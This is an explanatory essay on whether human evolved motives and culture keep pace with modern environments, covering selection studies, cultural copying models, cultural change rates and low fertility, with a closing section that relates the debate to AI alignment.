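Migration might create the illusion of such a trend. A simple analysis of the score for height in the same data gives an overwhelming signal of selection, but the signal vanishes after correction for population structure, the pattern of relatedness between groups. The schooling result was more robust. Akbari and colleagues found it again when they weighted the variants by their effects in East Asians, whose population history is separate. They also found it, more weakly, with weights from studies that compare members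 of the same family, which avoids most confusion between the effects of genes and family background.

There is fairly good evidence that selection acted on these variants, but it is much less clear what they did for the people who carried them. Selection cannot have acted on schooling or household income in Neolithic Europe, because neither existed there. Variants now associated with smoking became rarer over the same ten thousand years, but tobacco reached Europe only about 500 years ago, so selection cannot have been acting on smoking either. The variants associated with schooling also overlap heavily with variants that protect against traits related to diabetes. Perhaps selection favoured a healthier metabolism, and the variants' effects on the mind were a by-product. Akbari and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of selection on intelligence itself.

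The direction of selection has not lasted either. As Akbari and colleagues note, Kong and colleagues (2017) found that selection in Iceland over the last century lowered the genetic score for schooling, reversing the ancient trend. Yet Icelanders spent far longer in school by the end of that century, so inferring the genetic trend from their behavior would have given the wrong direction.

### Did human evolution speed up?

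Some geneticists and anthropologists reject the view that genes lag behind cultural change. In *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), the anthropologist John Hawks and four colleagues argued that human evolution has become much faster over the last 40,000 years. They examined 3.9 million points in the genome where people commonly differ. When a useful variant spreads quickly, it carries a long stretch of neighbouring DNA with it, which gradually breaks up over later generations. Long unbroken stretches are therefore a sign of recent selection, and the team found a great many.

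They then asked whether evolution could always have been this fast. If a constant rate had produced so many recent variants, people today would have less than a tenth of the genetic diversity they actually have in the places tested, and there would be implausibly many differences between humans and chimpanzees. They concluded that the rate must have risen. Mattmiller (2007), in a University of Wisconsin announcement, reports Hawks's estimate that selection over the past 5,000 years has been about 100 times faster than in any other period of human evolution.

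The proposed causes of faster adaptive evolution in humans are population growth and new ways of life. Collins (2013), in *Accelerating adaptive evolution in humans*, traces the idea about population growth to the geneticist R. A. Fisher, who argued that a larger population produces more mutations and so more chances of a useful one. The idea about new ways of life is that farming, towns and domestic animals changed which genetic variants were useful.

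Later work partly supports this. Geneticists have found that complete sweeps, in which a new variant spreads until everyone carries it, were rare over most of human evolution, and Hawks has added a note to his account of the paper saying that the science has changed. But acceleration would help explain a puzzle in the findings of Akbari and colleagues. If selection as widespread as they found had continued steadily for tens of thousands of years, distant populations should differ completely at many sites, but they do so at only a handful. Selection must have changed direction, become more intense recently, or both. Akbari and colleagues found signs of both, including stronger selection on immune and metabolic traits in the Bronze Age than before farming.

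If Hawks is right, people today do not have exactly the minds and bodies of Stone Age foragers. Farming began in the Near East more than 10,000 years ago, or more than 350 generations. At the rate in the worked example, an average would move by about seven standard deviations in that time. The scores that Akbari and colleagues highlight mostly moved by about one, but the example suggests that genes had time to adapt to farming wherever selection kept pushing in one direction. This weakens Hanson's claim that farming changed too fast for genes, at least for conditions that lasted for most of the farming era.

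The claim about industry still holds, because more mutations mean that more useful variants start to spread, but each still spreads at a speed set by its own advantage. A variant that begins as a single copy in a population of a million people and gains 5% on its rival every generation, a large advantage, needs roughly 290 generations, or 8,000 years, to reach half of all copies. Doubling the population doubles the supply of such variants but adds about 14 generations to the time each one takes. New mutations also matter less for motives than for traits like milk digestion, because motives probably depend on thousands of variants that are already common. For the three scores related to schooling and income, Akbari and colleagues had to remove between 449 and 1,056 sites before the signal of selection disappeared.

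One would also expect acceleration if a gap had opened, because selection is strong when people are poorly suited to their surroundings. The burst of adaptation after farming began therefore suggests that farming created a good deal of mismatch. In *Evolution Overdrive*, an interview with Hawks, Zorich (2008) raises the possibility that selection is now changing the genome faster than ever. Even if it is, ten generations is very little time for selection to act.

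### What low mortality and small families do

Selection needs some people to leave more descendants than others. In rich countries almost every child now survives and most families are small, so it is natural to suppose that selection has nearly stopped. The geneticist James Crow devised a measure that helps to test this, the opportunity for selection:

I = (variance in number of surviving children) / (average number of surviving children)²

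If everyone had exactly two surviving children, the index I would be zero and no trait could be under selection. I increases as the number of surviving children per person becomes more unequal relative to the average.

Childhood deaths once contributed a great deal to the opportunity for selection (the variance in relative fitness). Their contribution is the ratio of deaths to survivors, which is 0.5 if a third of children die before adulthood and about 0.01 if 1% do. That source of selection has almost disappeared, and with it most of the pressure on traits that helped children survive infections or hunger.

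Small families do not by themselves end selection, because women still differ in how many children they have. Take an invented population of 100 women, of whom 20 have no children, 20 have one, 40 have two, 15 have three and 5 have four. Their average is 1.65, and if all the children survive, I is 0.45. The women of Île aux Coudres, in the larger sample, had an average of 5.1 children who reached fifteen, with a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives an I of 0.47. The island's figure would be higher if the sample included women who never had children. When the average is below two, the difference between having no children and having four is large relative to that average. Stearns told Time that survival may no longer drive selection, but differences in women's fertility still can.

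The measure also sets an upper limit on how fast a trait's average can change. A trait's selection differential, in standard deviations, cannot exceed the square root of I, which is 0.67 for the invented population. With a heritability of 0.2, the average could then move by at most 0.13 standard deviations a generation, or one standard deviation in about 210 years. Reaching that limit would require the trait to explain all the differences in family size, with no effect from luck, health, money or a partner's wishes, and real traits explain far less.

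The traits that selection acts on have probably changed as well. Kirk, Blomberg and colleagues (2001), in *Natural selection and quantitative genetics of life-history traits in Western women*, used twins to estimate how much of the variation in reproductive success is due to genes. Their estimate, about 39%, was higher than they had expected, because selection normally removes such variation. They thought the most likely explanation was that selection has acted on different traits since industrialisation and has not yet had time to remove the genetic variation in them.

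For some mismatches, this change could remove the selection pressure altogether. If a strong sweet tooth harms people too late in life to affect how many children they raise or how well those children do, then S and R are both zero. Apart from random drift, the taste for sugar would stay the same, however slowly the world around it changed.

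## Can culture adapt where genes are too slow?

A custom such as avoiding sweets can spread through a town within a few years without any genetic change. Whether culture can correct other outdated behaviour this way depends on whom people copy and whether anyone still checks that the copied behaviour works.

### Rogers's copiers

Copying seems advantageous, since eating what a healthy neighbour eats is safer than sampling unknown mushrooms. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988) used an imaginary species, the snerdwump, to test a stronger claim made by some evolutionary theorists, that culture must raise fitness because selection would otherwise have removed the capacity for it. He found that this reasoning fails.

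His equations are easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose villagers can plant a crop that suits wet conditions or one that suits dry conditions. Those who plant the right crop raise 3 children on average, and those who plant the wrong one raise 1. Each generation has a 20% chance of a climatic upset, after which wet and dry conditions are equally likely, so conditions switch about once in ten generations. Some villagers are individual learners, who test both crops. They always choose correctly, but testing reduces their average by half a child, to 2.5. The rest are copiers, who avoid that loss by planting whatever a randomly chosen member of the previous generation planted.

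The first copier does very well because everyone she might copy has tested the crops. Her information is only one generation old and is right 90% of the time, so on average she has 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 children. Children inherit their parents' way of learning in Rogers's model, so copying spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, and their information comes from older and older tests of the crops. If everyone copied, nobody would notice a change in the climate, and the villagers would be right only half the time.

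| Share of copiers | Children per individual learner | Children per copier | Village average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.50 | 2.80 | 2.50 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| 75% | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.31 |
| Everyone | none left | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Copiers have more children than individual learners until 75% of the village copies, so copying spreads to that level. The average is then 2.5 children, the same as if nobody copied. The village would do best with about half its people copying, but selection still favors copying beyond that point.

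Rogers thought human culture was plainly adaptive, since it has let people settle in places where their primate ancestors could not live. But he argued that selection can produce a capacity for culture that does not raise average fitness, so if human culture does raise it, the reason must be something the model leaves out.

### What the speed of change does to copying

Faster change makes inherited information less useful. If the chance of an upset in each generation rises from 20% to 40%, the first copier has only 2.6 children, and copying stops spreading when a third of the village copies. At 50%, when the climate switches about once in four generations, even the first copier does no better than an individual learner, so copying cannot spread. People can reduce this problem by copying their peers instead of their elders, because a peer's information may be months old rather than decades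 old.

In this model, slower change can raise average fitness, but not permanently. Suppose the chance of an upset falls to 2%. While three-quarters of the villagers are still copiers, the share who plant the right crop rises from 81% to 97%. But copiers now have 2.9 children each, so copying spreads again until 98% of the village copies. By then only 76% plant the right crop, and the average is back at 2.5 children. The gain might still last for centuries, because genetic selection would take many generations to change how people learn.

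Rogers calculates that heavy copying and accurate behaviour go together only when the environment changes slowly. For 90% of people to copy others and the correlation between behaviour and environment to be 0.9, the environment must stay the same for an average of 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years.

### When copying does raise fitness

Rogers lists abilities that human learners have but the copiers in his model lack. People can choose whom to copy instead of copying at random, improve on what they copied, and decide to test the crops themselves when the inherited choice looks doubtful.

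Choosing whom to copy can spread a useful technique quickly. Suppose that 10% of hunters use a better arrow, and that each young hunter observes three older ones and copies the most successful. If hunters with the better arrow always get better results, every young hunter who observes at least one of them will adopt it. Its share rises from 10% to 27%, 61% and then 94% in three rounds of learning. Under random copying, it would stay at about 10%. A gene variant with a 5% advantage needs hundreds of generations to spread through a population.

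Checking a copied crop also helps. Suppose that every villager first copies a crop, then checks how it is doing, and tests both crops only if the copied one is failing. The check reduces a villager's number of children by 0.1. Nine in ten will have copied the right crop and have 2.9 children. The others also do the full test and have 2.4. The average is 2.85, well above the 2.5 in Rogers's version, because villagers now do the full test only when they need it. With these numbers, however, if the chance of an upset fell below about 13%, villagers who copied without checking would have more children than those who checked, and unchecked copying would start to spread.

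Improving on what one copies matters most over long periods. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson have developed much of the theory of how this works. They describe (1996) how young rats come to prefer a food after smelling it on other rats' fur. This saves the rats some risk, but any of them could have discovered the food alone. People add small improvements to what they learn, and after enough generations a community has techniques, such as kayak building, that none of its members could have invented alone.

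Cultural adaptation seems to be faster in large, dense, well-connected populations. In Henrich's (2004) model, most people who imitate an expert do slightly worse than the expert, but a few do better, and a larger group is more likely to contain one of those few. If the group becomes too small, even its best learners may do worse than their teachers in every generation, so skills decay. Henrich finds support in the archaeology of Tasmania, whose small population was isolated for thousands of years.

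*The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* explains that in stable or slowly changing environments, learning typically slows genetic evolution by making individuals with different genes behave more alike. If a custom keeps everyone in a town away from sugar, a strong sweet tooth no longer harms the people who have one, and selection stops acting against the genes behind it. The custom prevents the harm but leaves the taste for sugar in place, so the harm would return if the custom lapsed.

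### How the same habits spread maladaptive behaviour

A young hunter who copies the best archer in camp cannot tell whether the archer succeeds because of the length of his arrows, the way he draws the bow, or something else. The safest course is to copy everything, which may include the archer's prayers, diet and opinions about marriage. Often learners cannot judge skill directly, so they copy people whom others treat with respect. This is sensible if respect usually goes to people who are good at something useful, but harmful habits can also spread because admired people have them.

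The problem is worst for habits that affect how many children people have. Genes pass only to descendants, but a childless teacher can influence hundreds of pupils. Suppose 90 of 100 adults marry early and have 2.2 children each, while the other 10 marry late and have 1.1. Late marriage leaves time for study, so half the teachers are late marriers. If every child copied its parents, late marriage would fall from 10% to about 5% in the next generation. But if a quarter of the children copy a teacher instead, it rises to about 16%, even though late marriers have half as many children. We would need demographic evidence to tell whether something like this explains small families in real populations.

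Boyd and Richerson argue that people could not filter out every harmful custom without losing the benefit of culture. Copying is useful because it saves people the effort of finding out for themselves, and a learner who evaluated every custom would lose that saving. In the village example, villagers who check customs have more children than those who copy blindly only if the effort of checking lowers their average number of children by less than 0.15. Rejecting anything unfamiliar would take less effort, but it would also keep out useful novelties. Selection should therefore favour rules for copying that do well on average, even though they sometimes lead people to adopt maladaptive behaviour.

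Some behaviours are much harder to check than others. A farmer learns within a season whether a crop has failed, and a person who eats a bad mushroom finds out within hours. Someone who wanted to know whether marrying at 20 or at 30 leads to more grandchildren would have to wait half a century, and a single family's result would be mostly luck. So Boyd and Richerson's argument applies most strongly to values that affect descendants slowly or indirectly.

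The argument doesn't establish how much maladaptive behaviour to expect. Copying must have raised fitness on average under the conditions in which human learning evolved, or selection would not have favoured relying on it so heavily, but it need not raise fitness now. In a small band, most people a child could copy were relatives or neighbours with families of their own. Children today also learn from people in schools, books and on screens, who gained their influence in ways that may have little to do with raising children.

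Rogers's results count against assuming that behaviour serves reproduction merely because selection built the capacity to learn it. They also count against dismissing evolutionary explanations merely because people have culture. Rogers expected some behaviours to track the environment much better than others. For example, the Aché, foragers in eastern Paraguay, choose their prey much as a simple model of efficient foraging predicts. He suggested that this is because the supply of animals changes too fast for tradition to be a good guide, so hunters rely on their own experience.

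### How fast does culture change?

The archaeologist Charles Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. The artefacts included arrowheads, pots, clay pipes and longhouses, and he used only traits that archaeologists could measure along one dimension, such as the length of a blade or the thickness of a pot. He expressed every rate in the same way:

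rate = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average size at the beginning and end of a period, and Δt is its length in millions of years.

Comparing rates of cultural and genetic change measured over different intervals is misleading, because both look slower over longer intervals, in which reversals partly cancel out. Perreault therefore fitted a curve to each set of rates and compared the curves over equal intervals. Over one year, artefacts typically changed by 2.2% and animals by 1.4%. Over a thousand years, artefacts changed by about 42% and animals by about 6%.

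Perreault's curve implies that a typical artefact changes by about 23% in 280 years. The Framingham study predicted a much smaller genetic change over the same ten generations, less than 2% in women's height.

A 2020 study appeared to contradict him. Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and their colleagues analysed 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 articles from the British Medical Journal. They tracked features such as loud guitars, engine power and article topics over about fifty years, and compared their rates of change with those of moths, snails and Darwin's finches. The cultural products generally changed no faster than the animals, according to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*.

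Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of animals. Lambert and his colleagues chose some of the best-known cases of rapid evolution in the wild, in species that produce a new generation about once a year. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that the relevant comparison is with a species that reproduces as slowly as humans. If moths took 28 years to produce each generation but changed by the same amount per generation, they would evolve 28 times more slowly, and songs that keep pace with real moths would change 28 times as fast as these slow-breeding ones. Leroi agrees that even the slowest of the cultural products evolved faster than human biology. But he defends the comparison with moths by arguing that songs have short generations too, since one song can inspire another within about a year.

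The two studies also measured different things. Perreault measured the sizes of artefacts, whereas Lambert and his colleagues mostly measured the mix of styles and subjects in large collections. Guitar rock can go out of fashion and return without much lasting change in the collection as a whole. The team attributed this stability to "some constraining force", according to Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn’t evolving that quickly*, and Leroi thinks the force is largely people's love of the familiar. The team had no data on computers or mobile phones, which Leroi would expect to have changed much faster.

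Neither study measured adaptation, and Perreault did not try to separate useful changes from fashion or drift. He also cautions that his results may not extend to social norms, institutions or political structures. His evidence shows that culture can change fast enough to keep up with a changing environment, at least in technology, but not whether the changes help people adapt to it.

### Norms that nobody can change alone

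In his 1922 book *Social Change*, the sociologist William Ogburn argued that technology changes faster than the rest of a culture, and he called the result "cultural lag". In one of his examples, industrial machinery injured American workers for decades before the law gave them a reliable right to compensation. Ogburn was concerned with how well the parts of a society fit together and did not measure the lag by how many descendants people leave, but his thesis is an early form of the claim that values can fall behind.

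One reason for such a lag is that some behaviours benefit people only if others adopt them too. Suppose that families pay a ruinous dowry whenever a daughter marries. Every family might be better off if the custom ended, but a family that stops paying while the others continue will find no husband for its daughter. Experimenting teaches families to keep paying, and so does copying successful families, since they all pay. Both ways of learning lead people to the best response to what everyone else is already doing.

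Many different norms, including harmful ones, can persist because people shun or punish those who break them. Boyd and Richerson (2010), in *Transmission coupling mechanisms*, review cultural group selection, a process that could favor some of these norms over others. Groups with some norms survive, grow or attract imitators more than groups with others, so their norms become more common. This requires groups to stay different long enough for the differences to affect how they fare. Cultural differences meet that condition more easily than genetic ones, because migrants who marry into a group bring their genes but often adopt its customs.

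To find out how fast this could work, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, collected records of groups that disappeared in New Guinea. Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports that between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans disappeared per 25-year generation, depending on the people, with a median of 16.7%. Usually a clan lost a war to a neighbour, and most of its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans. The members survived, but the clan no longer existed as a group with its own customs.

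A simple calculation converts these rates into centuries. Suppose 10% of clans have a protective norm, and surviving clans divide the land of vanished ones in proportion to their numbers. The norm then reaches 90% of clans in ln 81 / ln k generations, where k is the survival rate of clans with the norm divided by that of clans without it.

| Clans without the norm lost per generation | Time to spread if the norm prevents every loss | Time to spread if it halves the risk |
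|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 6,800 years | 13,600 years |
| 16.7% | 600 years | 1,150 years |
| 31.3% | 290 years | 540 years |

At the median rate, a very useful norm would need about six centuries to spread, and a moderately useful one more than a thousand years. Most norms would probably take even longer, because luck, numbers and terrain decide many wars. Turchin adds that clans usually fight others who speak the same language and share much of the same culture, so replacing one clan with another changes the culture little. Competition between language groups is far slower. More than a thousand languages survive in New Guinea, which he takes as a sign that language groups there rarely eliminate one another. He contrasts the island with the Eurasian steppe, where Iranian, Turkic, Mongolic and Russian speakers in turn spread over thousands of kilometres of grassland.

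These speeds fit Hanson's account of the farming era better than his critics might expect. By his figures, the farming economy doubled about every thousand years, so selection between groups had time to spread a useful norm while conditions stayed roughly the same. At its present pace, the industrial economy would double about 40 times in six centuries. Hanson also claims that selection between cultures has since weakened, which would make useful norms spread even more slowly.

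A struggling society can change without losing a war by imitating a more successful one, which may take decades rather than centuries. But like the young hunter, the imitators have to guess which customs made the other society successful, and they usually adopt only some of them. Governments can also change a norm for everyone at once, as Sweden did when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single morning in 1967. This solves the problem that nobody can change alone, but it works only as well as people understand which norm would be better.

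Culture is therefore best at adjusting tools, foods and techniques, which one person can try alone and whose results soon become visible. It is much worse at adjusting dowries, feuds and rules about rank, because anyone who departs from them alone suffers for it, and selection between groups takes centuries to change them. Family size shares features of both. A couple can decide to have more children without anyone else's agreement, but they lose money, time and career opportunities immediately, while the effect on their number of descendants takes generations to appear. People who copy whoever seems to be doing well will notice those losses long before any difference in the number of great-grandchildren.

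## Does low fertility show that evolved motives no longer track reproduction?

Over the past two centuries, death rates and birth rates have fallen across most of the world, while people have become much richer. Demographers call the fall in both rates the demographic transition. Death rates usually fall first, so a population grows quickly until birth rates fall too.

*Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* divides Europe's fertility decline into two stages. Between the later nineteenth century and about 1970, mothers went from typically having more than five children to having fewer than three. Women then began to postpone motherhood. They had typically become mothers by 25, but in countries such as Germany and Spain they now usually do so at around 30 and often have fewer than two children. In Africa, fertility began to fall only in the late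 twentieth century, according to Liu and Lummaa (2013).

The usual measure of fertility is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current birth rates for each age. Where few children die, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the latest revision, gives a world rate of 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, according to *Global Population to Peak This Century*, a summary by the think tank IISD. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the UN has missed some recent declines. They estimate that the world rate for 2026 is 2.19 or less, just under their estimate of the world's replacement level, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first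 time*.

| Country | Total fertility rate, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.51 |
| Australia | 1.50 |
| Iran | 1.35 |
| Japan | 1.14 |
| Colombia | 1.01 |
| Singapore | 0.87 |
| Thailand | 0.87 |

Very low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. The rates for Mexico, Iran, Colombia and Thailand come from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick. The others are official figures, taken from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Births, Australia, 2025* (2026), Japan Herald's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025* and IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

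These rates somewhat understate how many children women will eventually have, because births that women postpone are missing from this year's count. If the average age at birth rises by a year over a decade, the rate is about 10% too low during that decade. A correction of that size would raise Japan's rate to about 1.27, still far below replacement.

### Why wealth makes small families a puzzle

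Low fertility shared by a whole population would not by itself show a gap between people's values and what selection favours, because fitness is relative to others in the population. It is harder to explain why the people who could afford the most children do not have the most.

Animals with more food generally raise more young, and in a range of pre-industrial societies, people with more wealth and status, at least among men, had more children. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, argued that this pattern reverses in modern cities. He reviewed evidence that people with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children. The exceptions, whom sociobiologists cited most often, were people who had their families between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising. Vining called the reversal the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of social behaviour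 as a product of natural selection. In 1998 the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder was still asking, in the title of a review, whether anyone was closer to an evolutionary explanation. Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, thought that perhaps no challenge for any model of fertility was bigger than explaining why families shrank as living standards rose.

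The reversal is not universal. It appears among Chilean women in *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, but in some rich countries poor men are the most likely to remain childless. Even a flat relationship would need explaining, because a lawyer who earns five times as much as a cleaner could feed and house far more children but rarely has that many.

Small families are the strongest single case for a gap between evolved motives and reproduction. Family size is the only symptom on Hanson's list that bears directly on fitness, and researchers can compare people who live in the same environment.

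The case is still incomplete, because the parent with the most children may not have the most descendants. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* presents evidence from church registers in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland that having a large family reduced how well the children survived and reproduced. If this reduction is now large enough, small families could be adaptive.

### Why do people have so few children?

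Some evolutionary researchers think that small families are adaptive. They argue that parents with fewer children can give each one more money and attention, and that these children then do well enough to raise more children than they otherwise would, or at least to avoid falling into poverty and having none.

The advantage has to be large. Suppose one couple has four children, another has two, and the larger family's descendants average two children each. The first couple will have 16 great-grandchildren. To match them, the second couple's children and grandchildren would have to average 2.83 children each. So for small families to catch up, their descendants must at some point have noticeably more children than other people.

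In another version, small, rich families survive rare disasters that wipe out everyone else. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reports that modellers have found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which families that have few children, and have them late, outlast other families.

Mismatch is the main alternative, and it has two forms. The simpler one is that contraception has cut the link between sexual desire and having children. This must be part of the explanation, but it does not explain why people want to prevent births. Europe's fertility decline began long before the pill, and couples in many countries relied heavily on withdrawal. Colleran points out that women who use contraception in sub-Saharan Africa often have more children than those who don't, perhaps because contraception also helps couples space births.

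The other form of mismatch concerns status. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that people evolved to seek wealth and standing, and to weigh the number of their children against both, because wealth and standing once reliably led to surviving children. In a modern economy, almost every child survives and few people are too poor to reproduce. But parents can spend almost without limit on a child's education, since a better school or a further degree is always available. They therefore keep investing in each child beyond the point where it brings them more grandchildren. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* adds some support, reporting that in developing countries the best evidence that siblings compete for their parents' resources comes from the more urban and economically developed areas.

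Small families could also spread by imitation, as people copy teachers, professionals and others who gained their position partly by having few children. If so, the decline in fertility should spread through social contact. Colleran describes a model in which contact between groups leads people to prefer fewer children at lower levels of education than they otherwise would. This fits evidence that the decline begins among educated people and then reaches neighbouring groups at ever lower levels of development, especially those that share a language or religion. Imitation is less good at explaining how the decline starts, because someone with high standing must already have a small family before others can copy them.

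The psychologist Lesley Newson and her colleagues propose that people have fewer children when relatives make up less of their social world. A woman's mother has a genetic interest in her children that a coworker lacks. If relatives encourage childbearing slightly more than other people do, moving away for school and work gradually removes that encouragement. Each generation then passes on slightly weaker norms in favour of having children than the last.

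*Influences on Communication about Reproduction* (Newson, Postmes and colleagues, 2006) tested part of this idea by asking 379 women to read a story in which a childless woman, Nicola, asks an older woman whether to have a baby. Some participants played Nicola's mother and others her friend. In the version where Nicola's husband was dying and she would have to raise the child alone, the odds that a participant favoured pregnancy were about 70% lower among the "mothers" than among the "friends". In the version where she was happily married, the mothers' odds were about twice the friends', but that difference could easily be due to chance.

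Newson and colleagues take this as evidence of an evolved bias towards the choice that best serves a relative's reproduction. The evidence is weak. The hypothesis is about what people tell each other, but the role participants played had no reliable effect on the advice they wrote. The difference appeared in what they said they themselves believed afterwards. Participants may also have been acting out their culture's idea of a cautious mother. Outside the laboratory, people with wider social networks do tend to limit their families first, but they also meet more people with small families whom they could copy. Colleran notes that relatives' effects on fertility vary widely from place to place.

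| Explanation | Do small families eventually leave more descendants? | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive choice of quality | Yes | People with middling numbers of children leave the most descendants |
| Mismatch in sexual desire | No | Fertility falls where people can easily prevent conception |
| Mismatch in striving for status | No | Children from small families become richer and better educated |
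| Copying | No | Fertility falls along lines of social contact |
| Less influence from relatives | No | Fertility falls as people spend less time with relatives |

Counting descendants can therefore test the adaptive account against all the others, but it cannot distinguish between the others, which may all be partly right. Colleran suggests that the decline in fertility could start, spread and persist for different reasons.

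### What happened to the descendants of small families in Sweden

According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, behavioural ecologists had mostly assumed that people in industrial countries do not maximise fitness. This may be one reason they studied these populations less than small-scale societies. Testing the assumption requires complete records spanning several generations, such as those in Sweden.

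In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) studied 13,672 babies born alive at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, excluding people they could not trace and those who emigrated permanently. Hospital records and the 1930 census showed how many children the babies' parents had and what work the head of the household did. A national register linked the babies to all their descendants born by the end of 2009. By then, almost all their grandchildren had been born, as had some of their great-grandchildren.

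The families lived through much of Sweden's demographic transition. The babies' parents had 3.2 children on average, but the babies grew up to have 1.7.

Goodman and colleagues measured success in two ways. For social success they used school marks, university entry and family income. For reproductive success they recorded who survived to 16, who married by 40 and how many children each person had. They also estimated each original baby's long-term fitness from the descendants alive in 2009:

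estimated fitness = sum, over living descendants, of (relatedness × children still expected)

Relatedness is 0.5 for a child and 0.25 for a grandchild, and it halves with each further generation. A granddaughter who could still expect 1.8 children, for example, would add 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45 to the total. The expected numbers of children came from Swedish birth and death rates for 2009.

The table compares the babies by the families they came from. The figures are in standard deviations, adjusted for birthweight, the mother's age and other circumstances. A positive number means the group named first did better.

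| Outcome for the babies | From families of 1–2 children, compared with 7 or more | From professional or managerial families, compared with unskilled manual |
|---|---|---|
| School marks | +0.33 | +0.41 |
| University entry | +0.96 | +1.41 |
| Family income | +0.21 | +0.77 |
| Estimated fitness | −0.12 | +0.10 |

Growing up in a small family helped children get ahead, especially if the family was already well off. Part of the advantage reached the original parents' grandchildren and great-grandchildren, but it faded. The number of children the original parents had accounted for 2.0% of the variation in education among their children, 1.1% among their grandchildren and 0.3% among their great-grandchildren.

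The advantage did not lead to more descendants. Children from large families were somewhat more likely to die young, but those from the largest families still had slightly higher fitness on average than those from the smallest. In later generations, descendants of small families were no more likely to survive or marry than descendants of large families, and they did not have more children.

Goodman and colleagues also looked at how many children the babies went on to have. The number of grandchildren and the estimate of fitness rose in an almost straight line with the number of children, without levelling off even in the largest families, so someone with four children could expect about twice as many descendants as someone with two. This was true whether people came from richer or poorer homes. If limiting family size led to more descendants in the long run, people with middling numbers of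 children should have had the most.

The relationship between status and fitness in these families is more complicated than Vining's account suggests. People from professional homes had slightly higher fitness than those from unskilled homes, mainly because fewer of the men remained childless. That may reflect the period, since people born between 1915 and 1929 mostly started families in years Vining treated as exceptional. Two generations later, descendants of the high-status families had fewer children by 2009, but largely because these families had been having children later, so the descendants were still young.

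These families provide the most direct evidence against the adaptive account, but the test is imperfect because family sizes were not assigned at random. Couples with good health or happy marriages may have had both more children and more successful ones, which would hide some of the harm a large family does to each child's prospects. But the hidden harm would have to be very large, because four children produce no more grandchildren than two only if each has, on average, at most half as many children.

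The theory that small rich families survive disasters is harder to rule out, because Sweden stayed out of both world wars and the study covers less than a century. The study is also limited to one region of a country with a generous welfare state. Goodman and colleagues expect small families to bring larger social benefits where the state does less for poor children. It is unclear whether the reproductive results would differ there too. Earlier studies in other rich countries had also found no reproductive gain from small families, though they had smaller samples and only one generation of follow-up.

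Cully and Shenk (2024), in *Ecological Evolutionary Demography*, credit their field with solving the puzzle of low fertility. The field may have explained why parents in a modern economy find it worthwhile to invest more in fewer children. That would not make the choice adaptive, and in 2016 Colleran knew of no evidence that small families eventually have as many descendants as large ones. Kaplan's account of status fits the Swedish results best, since the small families gained the status he thinks people strive for. But copying and weaker ties to relatives could have produced the same pattern.

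### Do eight billion people show that the motives still work?

The writers Jacob Cannell and Kaj Sotala have challenged the idea that human motives no longer track reproduction. Their arguments were part of a debate over whether human evolution gives reason to worry about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

Cannell argues that the human population could not have grown as it has if evolved motives had stopped leading to reproduction. It has risen from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion today, an extraordinary success for a large mammal.

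History supports him more than the fall in births might suggest. By Hanson's figures, the farming population doubled about once every 40 generations, or grew by less than 2% a generation. So although women in farming societies often bore five or more children, on average they can have raised only slightly more than two to adulthood. The world average today is about the same despite fewer births, because far fewer children die. People also still want sex, mostly want children, and look after them devotedly. Even in the Swedish group, which averaged 1.7 children, about three-quarters became parents.

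But the size of a population reflects births and deaths over many decades, so it is weak evidence of what people's motives lead them to do now. Much of the growth since 1800 happened because deaths fell while births were still high. The population is still growing, although fertility in most countries is below replacement, because the large generations of recent decades are now having children. IISD reports that the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A population can therefore keep growing for decades after its fertility has dropped too low to sustain it.

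A headcount is also the wrong measure, because it compares humans with other species or with their own past. The gap between evolved motives and reproduction concerns differences between people in the same environment. Hunger and disease once limited how many children a farming couple could raise. Those limits have almost disappeared in Sweden, where people who had four children left far more descendants than people who had two. Cannell's argument counts against the claim that evolved motives have stopped producing children, but it does not show that people have as many children as selection would now favour.

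Sotala objects to treating fitness as a goal that evolution set for people and that they have missed. He argues that selection favours particular traits in particular environments, and that fitness measures how strongly it does so. On this view, humans still value many of the things they were selected to value, and a fall in the birth rate does not change that.

He is right that selection has no goals, so a couple who stop at one child are not malfunctioning. They may have the same desires for sex, status and healthy children that their ancestors had. But the gap is between what people do and what would leave more descendants in the same conditions, so it doesn't depend on evolution having a goal. If fitness measures the strength of selection, the Swedish records show fairly strong selection for having more children than most people had.

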